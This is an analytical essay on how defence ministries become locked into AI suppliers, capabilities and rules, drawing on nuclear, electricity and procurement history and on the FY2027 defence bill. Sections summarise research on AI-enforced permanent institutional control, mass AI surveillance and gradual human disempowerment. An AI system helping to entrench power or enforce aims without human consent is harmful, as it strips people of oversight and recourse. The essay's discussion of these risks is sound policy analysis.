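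Old ciphers stayed in use because the sender and receiver both needed the same one. Two headquarters can exchange a report in English even if each wrote it with a different AI model, so the need for compatibility should do little to lock agencies into a particular model. It should matter more for data platforms, because offices that share a live map need the same data formats and access rules. These are inferences from the history of ciphers, and only evidence about AI can confirm them.

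### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Many writers on AI policy draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Some discuss the first attempts to control atomic energy, and others discuss strategic rivalry, international institutions or domestic safety regulation.

Hatz accepts that nuclear weapons and AI differ greatly. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear work from early on, whereas companies lead in AI. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software. Hiroshima also left broad agreement about the danger of the bomb, but no such agreement exists about AI.

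Even so, Hatz argues that strategists can adapt concepts from the nuclear comparison, such as deterrence. The comparison also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. In one of the reviewed studies, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard AI agreements as fair if they lock in one country's advantage. Because senior officials took such plans seriously in the 1940s, people who propose equally drastic controls on AI can point to a precedent.

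Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the review was likely to leave out writers who reject the comparison. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the comparison than of whether it leads to good policy.

Nuclear history is most useful for understanding how rivalry contributes to lock-in, and least useful for understanding the role of suppliers. The US government owned the plants that made material for its bombs, so it had no commercial supplier that could refuse its terms as Anthropic did.

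### The comparison with electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that electricity is a better guide. They class both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into many uses and depend on related inventions for much of their benefit. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and changed the building's layout. In the United States this happened mainly in the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

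Ding and Dafoe find similar delays in armed forces.

| Use of electricity | Introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Aircraft radio | 1916–18 | First World War | 1938 |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s | First World War | 1914 |
| Electrically powered army machine guns | 1950s | Vietnam War | 1960s |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Even Bradley Fiske, an officer who led much of the navy's electrification, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Others expected electric death rays. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the effects of a technology with as many uses as electricity are especially hard to foresee, which makes Collingridge's dilemma worse.

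By 1960 electrical equipment made up 30% of the cost of a British warship. Navies could not have managed without it, but under the working test they were not locked in, because none would have wanted to give it up.

Russian forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, but Russian industry relied on imported parts, such as high-voltage transformers, and could not make them when the First World War cut off supplies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans learned its plans from poorly protected messages. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which require a narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe take this as evidence that a broad civilian industry matters most for general-purpose technologies. They compare only two countries, and even the Russian submarines relied on German engines.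 But a country that rents all its AI from abroad could also find itself unable to replace it if a war cut off access.

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the timetable of electricity, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They add that adoption may be speeding up, and AI adoption has so far been much faster. The American military was using Claude in a war about two years after government agencies first adopted it. AI can run on computers and networks that armed forces already have, while electricity needed new generators and wiring. But Ding and Dafoe did not count buying a single dynamo as electrification, and reorganising a whole army around AI may still take decades.

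### Military incentives and private experts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through civilian life because of caution, regulation and the difficulty of changing how people work, but they make an exception for military AI. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, explains why these constraints are weaker in the military. Rivalry rewards early adoption, secrecy keeps outsiders from checking results, and the harm from mistakes falls largely on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians.

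Sullivan's main example is Israel, where AI tools helped the army raise the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. That is 730 times as many, although some of the increase must come from the war itself. Under international law, an army must weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, so an army that finds more lawful targets can kill many more civilians without breaking that rule. Outsiders can't tell how often the tools are wrong.

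An institution that doesn't suffer the consequences of its mistakes will value its existing system more than the public would, and will keep it longer. Who applies the working test is therefore especially important for military AI.

Sullivan also mentions that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in 2025, and treats this as a sign that the Pentagon can afford to waste money. Paying several suppliers also guards against depending on one, but the Pentagon still relied on Claude alone for classified work.

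Governments also face a trade-off when they rely on commercial experts, because giving the experts more freedom speeds up innovation but weakens government control over them. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) trace American policy on autonomous weapons through four periods and argue that the balance depends on how fast the technology is changing and how strong foreign rivals are.

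| | Moderate technological change | Rapid technological change |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate rivalry** | Government and companies build expertise together (1990s) | Companies largely regulate themselves (2000s to mid-2010s) |
| **Strong rivalry** | Government builds its own expertise (later 2010s) | Government sets strict rules for companies (early 2020s) |

Each arrangement caused dissatisfaction that led to the next, so none lasted. In the 2000s, for example, the US Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a programme to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army struggled to oversee the company, and the programme was cancelled.

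This is evidence against rules lock-in in the government's dealings with suppliers, but it does not cover surveillance powers. The theory fits the dates less neatly than the table suggests. Johansen and Kruck class the later 2010s as a period of moderate technological change, partly because patenting levelled off, but researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

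### Properties that change the mechanisms

AI differs from the older technologies in ways that can loosen one kind of lock-in and tighten another.

| Property of AI | Supplier lock-in | Capability lock-in | Rules lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial origin | Looser | Tighter | Looser for contract terms |
| Monthly turnover of models | Looser if the buyer keeps up | Little effect | Tighter |
| Copying at almost no cost | Mixed | Tighter | Tighter between rivals |
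| Instructions in ordinary language | Looser | Tighter | Little effect |
| Uneven reliability | Tighter | Looser if armies keep staff to check | Little effect |
| Replacement of staff | Little effect | Tighter | Tighter |

**Commercial origin.** The Pentagon could replace Claude because civilian demand had kept other suppliers in business. But AI companies hire the people a defence ministry would need to do the work itself. Fiske complained in 1896 that most of the navy's skilled electricians had left for civilian life, and Johansen and Kruck report that the Pentagon had similar trouble keeping AI experts in the 2010s. Commercial suppliers may also set limits on how the military uses their products. A ministry can escape those limits by changing supplier, which is easier than changing a law.

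AI models turn over monthly, which can make it cheaper for a ministry to change suppliers. Suppose retesting costs 5 units when the ministry moves to the same company's next model and 7 when it moves to a competitor's. A ministry that updates regularly has to spend the 5 anyway, so changing company adds only 2. If it would otherwise keep its old model, changing company adds the full 7. Turnover helps legislators less, because some of what they learn from experience is about models nobody uses any more, and agencies keep building their work around AI in the meantime.

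AI companies have no production lines of the kind Kurth described, because they can copy a trained model at almost no cost, provided they have enough computers to run it. But training a leading model costs so much that few companies can compete. Cheap copying also lets an institution give AI to its whole staff at once, so dependence can spread quickly.

Agreements between rivals are harder to reach when AI models can be copied. Hatz discusses a proposal to control advanced computer chips much as governments control uranium. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall every copy. An inspector who finds a data centre can't tell from outside what its computers are running, just as satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile. A state that can't verify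 what its rivals are doing has a reason to keep its own rules permissive.

**Instructions in ordinary language.** An officer can give the same written instructions to models from two companies, while programmers had to convert their software before moving it off the Honeywell machines. A successor can also read those instructions much more easily than the old code in MOCAS. However, the instructions leave out a lot, and each model fills the gaps in its own way, so they do not fully describe what the system does. Using ordinary language also lets people start using AI with little training, which speeds up adoption and therefore dependence.

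**Uneven reliability.** A model may do a difficult task well and then fail at an easier one, so a buyer needs extensive tests before changing supplier. If one model gets 1% of cases wrong and another gets 2% wrong, a ministry would have to check about 2,300 cases on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. With error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it would have to check about 23,500. Comparing good models can therefore take more testing than comparing bad ones. Unreliability could reduce capability lock-in if armies respond by keeping people who can check the answers, but an army that looks only at average performance may dismiss those people anyway.

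**Replacement of staff.** Radio changed a ship captain's job but did not replace the captain. AI can replace the analyst who would otherwise do the work by hand, notice mistakes or object to an abuse. If each person who knows about an illegal programme has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records after a leak by one contractor. Software can keep a detailed record for inspectors, but the record helps only if somebody with authority asks to see it.

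### Whether an institution could keep its aims indefinitely

In every historical case, the people in charge eventually died, retired or changed their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make an institution's aims last for millions of years, though it does not claim that this is likely. The paper defines AGI as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

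They also use "lock-in" differently, to mean a sharp narrowing of how the long-term future could turn out. Under the working test, an institution that kept its aims for ever would not be locked in, because it would choose them again. The people living under it might be locked in if they wanted something else and could not leave.

The argument begins with how an institution could preserve the aim. If the aim is only written down, later readers have to guess how it applies to situations the writers never imagined. An institution could instead store an AI system that understood the aim and could answer questions about it. If the institution kept copies in many places and used software that corrects errors, almost nothing short of a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would destroy the system.

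The elliptic-curve seeds show that preserving data is not enough, because every digit survived without an explanation for them. A stored AI system could improve on this by explaining itself. But it would have to learn about the new situation before judging it, and learning might change its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies for each important decision, presenting the facts to each in a different order, and comparing the answers. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect option. In the extreme case, it could stop scientific and philosophical progress so that difficult questions never arose.

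The institution would also need AI workers that faithfully pursued the aim. This requires solving the alignment problem, which nobody has yet done. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this part of the argument as less certain than the rest, but predicts that an institution without competitors could solve an easier version of the problem, because it could use slow and expensive methods.

One of their safeguards is to have many systems judge the same question and follow the majority. If 11 systems each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%. If all 11 share the same fault and fail together, the chance is still 10%. The proposal therefore gives the systems slightly different backgrounds. Copies of one model would still have much in common, so copying protects the aim against accidents better than against a mistake in the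 original.

The last step is to enforce the aim without human consent. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup. An institution that used AI for these jobs would no longer need their consent, and could also use AI to watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that, at 2022 prices, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, which comes to about $88,000 a year. Using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy at the time. If prices fell a hundredfold, it would cost $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

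The argument assumes an institution with no military or economic equal, and no defence ministry is in that position. A ministry with rivals can't stop technological progress or run the same AI systems for ever. It has to keep adopting new ones, and each replacement is a chance for its aims to change. The authors write that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to create such an institution.

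They would also have to agree on its aims. The Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on even two contract restrictions. Finnveden and colleagues consider disagreement a much larger obstacle than cost. They suggest that AI could help by enforcing a compromise that neither side could later abandon, and that an institution could become more stable gradually, even if not everything is settled at the start.

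History gives mixed evidence about how much difference AI would make. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most rulers lose power for reasons other than ageing, and AI's effect would depend heavily on whether it could prevent coups, revolts and invasions.

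### States that need their people less

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone planning it, which Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in 2025. As Jedlička summarises their argument, AI would replace people in one area after another, and institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, without a sudden seizure of power.

The argument about states starts from what they need from their people. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI, points out that over 70% of the British government's income comes directly from taxes on the population. Even dictators need people to staff their security services, and many revolutions have succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on crowds. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would resist, and that control of automated infrastructure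 could become more important than taxes on workers.

Taxes may be the weaker part of this argument. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the link between paying taxes and having a say in government is so important, but accepts that people have influence because the system needs them to work, and expects this to end. Oil states are a partial comparison, since some collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say. But they still need soldiers, so they do not show what would happen under a government that needed neither taxes nor soldiers from its citizens.

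Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. People who expect to lose their jobs or freedom organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did when their union demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security to soften the effects, while China's government can control both the technology and public debate about it. A single worldwide slide is therefore less likely than a mixture of reforms, conflicts and reversals.

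This is a good objection to any smooth forecast, but resistance can fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested, but the project continued. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that saboteurs might still be able to disrupt automated systems. But strikes and refusals work only while an institution needs the people who take part. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of powerful AI can provoke a political reaction before the technology arrives. If so, people may act while governments still depend on their work.

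## Ways to keep the option of leaving

Institutions, too, have the most room to act before they depend on a technology. The example of an army deciding whether to wait showed that it can be worth paying in advance to make a later exit cheap, and defence ministries have several ways to do this. Most of them make it easier to change supplier, but few help a service that can no longer work without the technology or a legislature that wants to change a long-standing legal power.

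| Measure | What it works against | Kind of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Modular design | Parts that fit only one company's system | Supplier |
| Rights to data and designs | Knowledge that only the supplier holds | Supplier |
| Several suppliers | Disappearance of competitors | Supplier |
| Government-built or open models | A supplier's power to withdraw | Supplier |
| Rehearsed removal | Unknown switching costs | Supplier, and capability if staff work without AI |
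| Staff trained in the older method | Loss of skills | Capability |
| Outside review | Secrecy | Mainly rules |

### Modular design

US law requires defence programmes to use modular designs, whose parts connect through published interfaces, "to the maximum extent practicable". GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) examined 20 programmes, and 14 reported using such designs to at least some extent. Others said the extra design work would add cost and time, but ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says DOD Must Improve Modular Open Systems Use in Weapons Development* reports that none of the 20 had formally compared the costs with the benefits. An earlier GAO review found that programmes did not consistently plan to check, before starting production, that their modular design had worked. Some of the 14 may therefore have intended a modular design without achieving one.

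Managers have little reason to calculate whether a modular design will save money in the long run. Suppose it adds 10 to the price of a system and cuts the cost of each later upgrade from 8 to 3. The programme recovers the extra 10 at the second upgrade. If upgrades come every five years, that takes ten years, and the manager who approved the spending will probably have left by then.

Designers also have to guess which parts a future buyer will want to replace. Maven's design let the Pentagon change AI models, but it does little to help the Pentagon change the platform. Attackers can also exploit the connections that make parts easy to replace, as they can with swappable ciphers.

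### Data rights and the F-35

A published interface lets a competitor attach a new part, but a mechanic may need the maker's drawings, test procedures and software to repair an existing one. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in October 2001. The Pentagon planned to leave support of the aircraft largely to the contractor and did not buy the rights to much of the technical data needed to maintain it. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the air force secretary, called this "acquisition malpractice". GAO found that year that the aircraft could fly only about 55% of the time and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. Missing technical data was one cause, along with a shortage of spare parts and delays in setting up military workshops.

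Congress is still trying to fix this 25 years after the contract. The House text of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets much of US military policy, includes a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about the F-35 data that the services need (*Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 8 December 2026). Another section would authorise multi-year contracts to buy the aircraft. A buyer can bargain for data most effectively before committing to such a contract.

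Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that earlier House and Senate versions of the bill would have changed the usual starting point for negotiations by giving the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default. These rights let the government share designs with other companies that work for it, but not for commercial use. The House version would have applied them to all technical data and software under a contract unless the contractor proved otherwise. The Senate version would have applied them only to noncommercial products, and so would probably have excluded most AI models. A company whose model is its main asset might refuse to sell on the House's terms.

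With AI, the most valuable rights may be those to the military's own data and the definitions that organise it. In Modern War Institute's *Shattering the software stovepipes*, a former head of the Maven programme describes software that determines which records refer to the same thing and how those things are related. A ministry that recovered its files without these definitions would have to work out again which reports concerned the same ship. Rights also have little value without people who can use them. The Fogbank engineers had the official records and still could not make the material.

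### Several suppliers at once

The president has adopted Emil Michael's remedy for the dependence on Claude, which is to use several models instead of one. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a memorandum of 5 June that gave the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors".

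A second supplier can bring better products and terms, but governments hesitate to pay for one because it looks like waste while the first performs well. From 1984 the US Air Force divided its orders for F-16 engines between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, and credited the competition with better warranties and more reliable engines. Congress later funded a second engine for the F-35, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion, because finishing it would have cost nearly as much again.

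Keeping alternative suppliers available is cheaper with AI, since civilian customers pay for most of the competitors' development. A commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, predicts that any company's lead in model performance will be brief, so a buyer may lose little by moving to the next-best model.

The suppliers may still share a weak point. Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing all three is about 0.01%. But if the agency uses all three through one platform that has a 2% chance of failing that year, the chance rises to slightly over 2%.

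Buyers also need a quick way to compare models. The defence law for fiscal 2026 ordered a standard assessment, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it is not due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. By then, the Pentagon may have replaced most of the models it uses today.

Having several suppliers also weakens any limits one company sets on military use, so people who want such limits will have to get them from Congress.

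### Government-built and open models

A ministry with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the supplier decides. It could train a model itself or download one whose developer has published the weights. Plummer (2025), a former defence official, warns in *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong* that in-house development would be slower, because the Pentagon lacks the talent, infrastructure and money to keep up with the leading companies. Plummer mentions joint ventures and open-source frameworks built for defence as possible compromises.

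Published weights save the cost of training, but someone still has to test the model, adapt it and run it on secure computers. The Pentagon also has fewer open models to choose from than a private company, because the fiscal 2026 law bans certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. An open model is probably most useful as a reserve that only has to keep essential work going until the ministry finds something better. If nobody updates it, it will fall behind, as the military version of Honeywell's operating system did.

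### Practising removal

When the Pentagon decided to replace Claude, forecasts of how long this would take ranged from three to 18 months. Rehearsing a switch would give a better estimate of the time and disruption involved before a real one is needed. For example, an army could disconnect one headquarters from its main model for a week and record which tasks stop, how long it takes to connect a substitute and how many more mistakes people make. If the headquarters lost a fifth of its output that week, that would be about 0.4% of its annual output.

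Since January 2025, an EU law has required banks to keep and test exit plans for the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. It is too early to know how well these plans would work if a large supplier failed.

The Pentagon could first rehearse a change of supplier in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where people can experiment without affecting operations. The fiscal 2026 law required it to set up a task force to promote sandboxes. But a sandbox lacks the pressure of real work, and any planned rehearsal is likely to make leaving look easier than it is, because everyone knows when the exercise will end and the old supplier can still help. A more realistic test would begin without warning and forbid that help.

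### Keeping people who can work without AI

An agency that switches from one model to another does not learn whether its staff could manage without any. Some evidence from medicine suggests that unaided skill can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of unaided colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22% of unaided ones afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

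The US Navy revived celestial navigation cheaply because some of its officers still knew the method. An army could likewise keep a reserve of people who know how to select targets by hand. Training 200 reservists for two weeks a year would take about eight person-years of their time. They could check some of Maven's answers and teach others if it failed, though they could not match its speed. Maven can handle 5,000 targets in a day, according to War on the Rocks, a national security magazine.

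The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 bill would order an assessment of how AI affects "essential warfighter skills" and put a senior official in charge of it, according to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The assessment would help officials notice if troops were losing a skill, but somebody would still have to pay for practice. The Pentagon's January strategy makes that harder by putting exercises without AI under review.

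### Outside review of secret programmes

Outside review can expose a secret programme that achieves little, as the oversight board's study of the telephone records programme did. Such review costs little money, but each outsider who learns a secret could reveal it. Reviewers also depend on the government they examine. In January 2025, for example, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members.

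Congress has created a limited form of review for autonomous weapons by requiring the Pentagon to send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving its own policy on these weapons. Basumallik and colleagues would require a second notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected. Without that second notice, a waiver meant for an emergency could continue for years with little scrutiny.

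### Current rules and the 2027 defence bill

The main federal guidance on buying AI is a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It tells agencies to guard against depending on one vendor, for example through contracts that let them move their data and models elsewhere. But it exempts national security systems, so it does not cover the classified networks where the Pentagon relied on Claude alone.

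Intelligence agencies have weaker guidance. The fiscal 2026 law ordered model contract terms to "minimize dependency on proprietary information" and encourage competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Agencies do not have to use these terms, and Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions* doubts that they will insist on them. Still, having a standard clause to point to strengthens a negotiator's position.

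The fiscal 2027 bill may go further, but it was not yet law in early December. The versions the two chambers released on 8 December still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The final law may not include the AI provisions that each chamber drafted over the summer.

According to Field's comparison, the Senate bill would require competition for AI models and cloud services, protect the government's exclusive rights to its data and rule out vendor lock-in. The *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office adds that contractors could not use the Pentagon's information to train commercial products. The House bill would let the Pentagon ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems. That would make it easier to order a platform's removal without making the removal itself any easier.

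The Senate provision draws on a 2025 proposal. Its House version, the *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, would require an annual public report on competition in the AI market. It would also let procurement officials grant exemptions from its data protections when they judged this necessary for national security, a reason that could apply to much of what the Pentagon buys. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, a separate bill from October would require large AI contractors to report more to the Pentagon, but its guidance for them would be voluntary.

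The Senate would write into law standards for human judgement over autonomous weapons and a list of prohibited uses. The House would tell the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year and include procedures to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. A later defense secretary could remove a limit in the current policy with a memorandum, but could not do that to a limit in law. A legal limit could also stay in force after it no longer suits the technology, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause of one to two years.

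### Whether to rebuild public capacity

Toh and Mullins think the military's dependence on private companies began long before AI. During the Second World War, government planners dictated terms to industry. From the late 1970s, the government gave up much of its ability to make and maintain weapons and manage their purchase, because it believed commercial competition would be faster and cheaper. After the Cold War, the defence industry shrank to a few dominant companies, and costs did not fall. The military now mostly rents its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the software that helps it choose targets.

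To reverse this, Toh and Mullins would first have the government employ people who can develop, maintain and oversee the data systems that models learn from and turn into intelligence. These experts could help with supplier lock-in and could also tell legislators when a system did not work. Employing them would not, on its own, preserve the ability to work without AI.

The case against governments building their own software is that they do it badly and that waiting for them is dangerous. DefenseScoop's *What happens inside the Pentagon is special* (2026), an opinion article, blames custom-built systems for the Pentagon's dependence on platforms that are expensive to run. The Pentagon's long failure to replace MOCAS supports this. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that added bureaucracy holds back tools that help commanders decide faster and more accurately.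 If a ministry builds its own version of a missile-warning tool it could have bought, people may die in an attack before it is ready. A rival that buys sooner may also gain an advantage that is hard to overcome.

Opponents also doubt that the government could do the work at the necessary scale. The CNAS commentary predicts that military demand for AI computing will far exceed what the government could supply itself. The White House plans to create a reserve of outside AI experts. ARI's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* interprets this plan as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently hire everyone it would need in a crisis.

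These are good reasons not to build government models and data centres on a large scale, but weaker reasons not to put data and testing under public control, which requires fewer people and stays useful as models change. If CNAS is right that no company's lead lasts long, a ministry will depend longest on the systems around the model, which is where Toh and Mullins want to begin. Being unable to change supplier can also cause delay, which in wartime could lead to deaths too. How much a ministry should spend to keep the ability to switch depends on how likely a break with a supplier is. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic only about two years after American agencies began using Claude.
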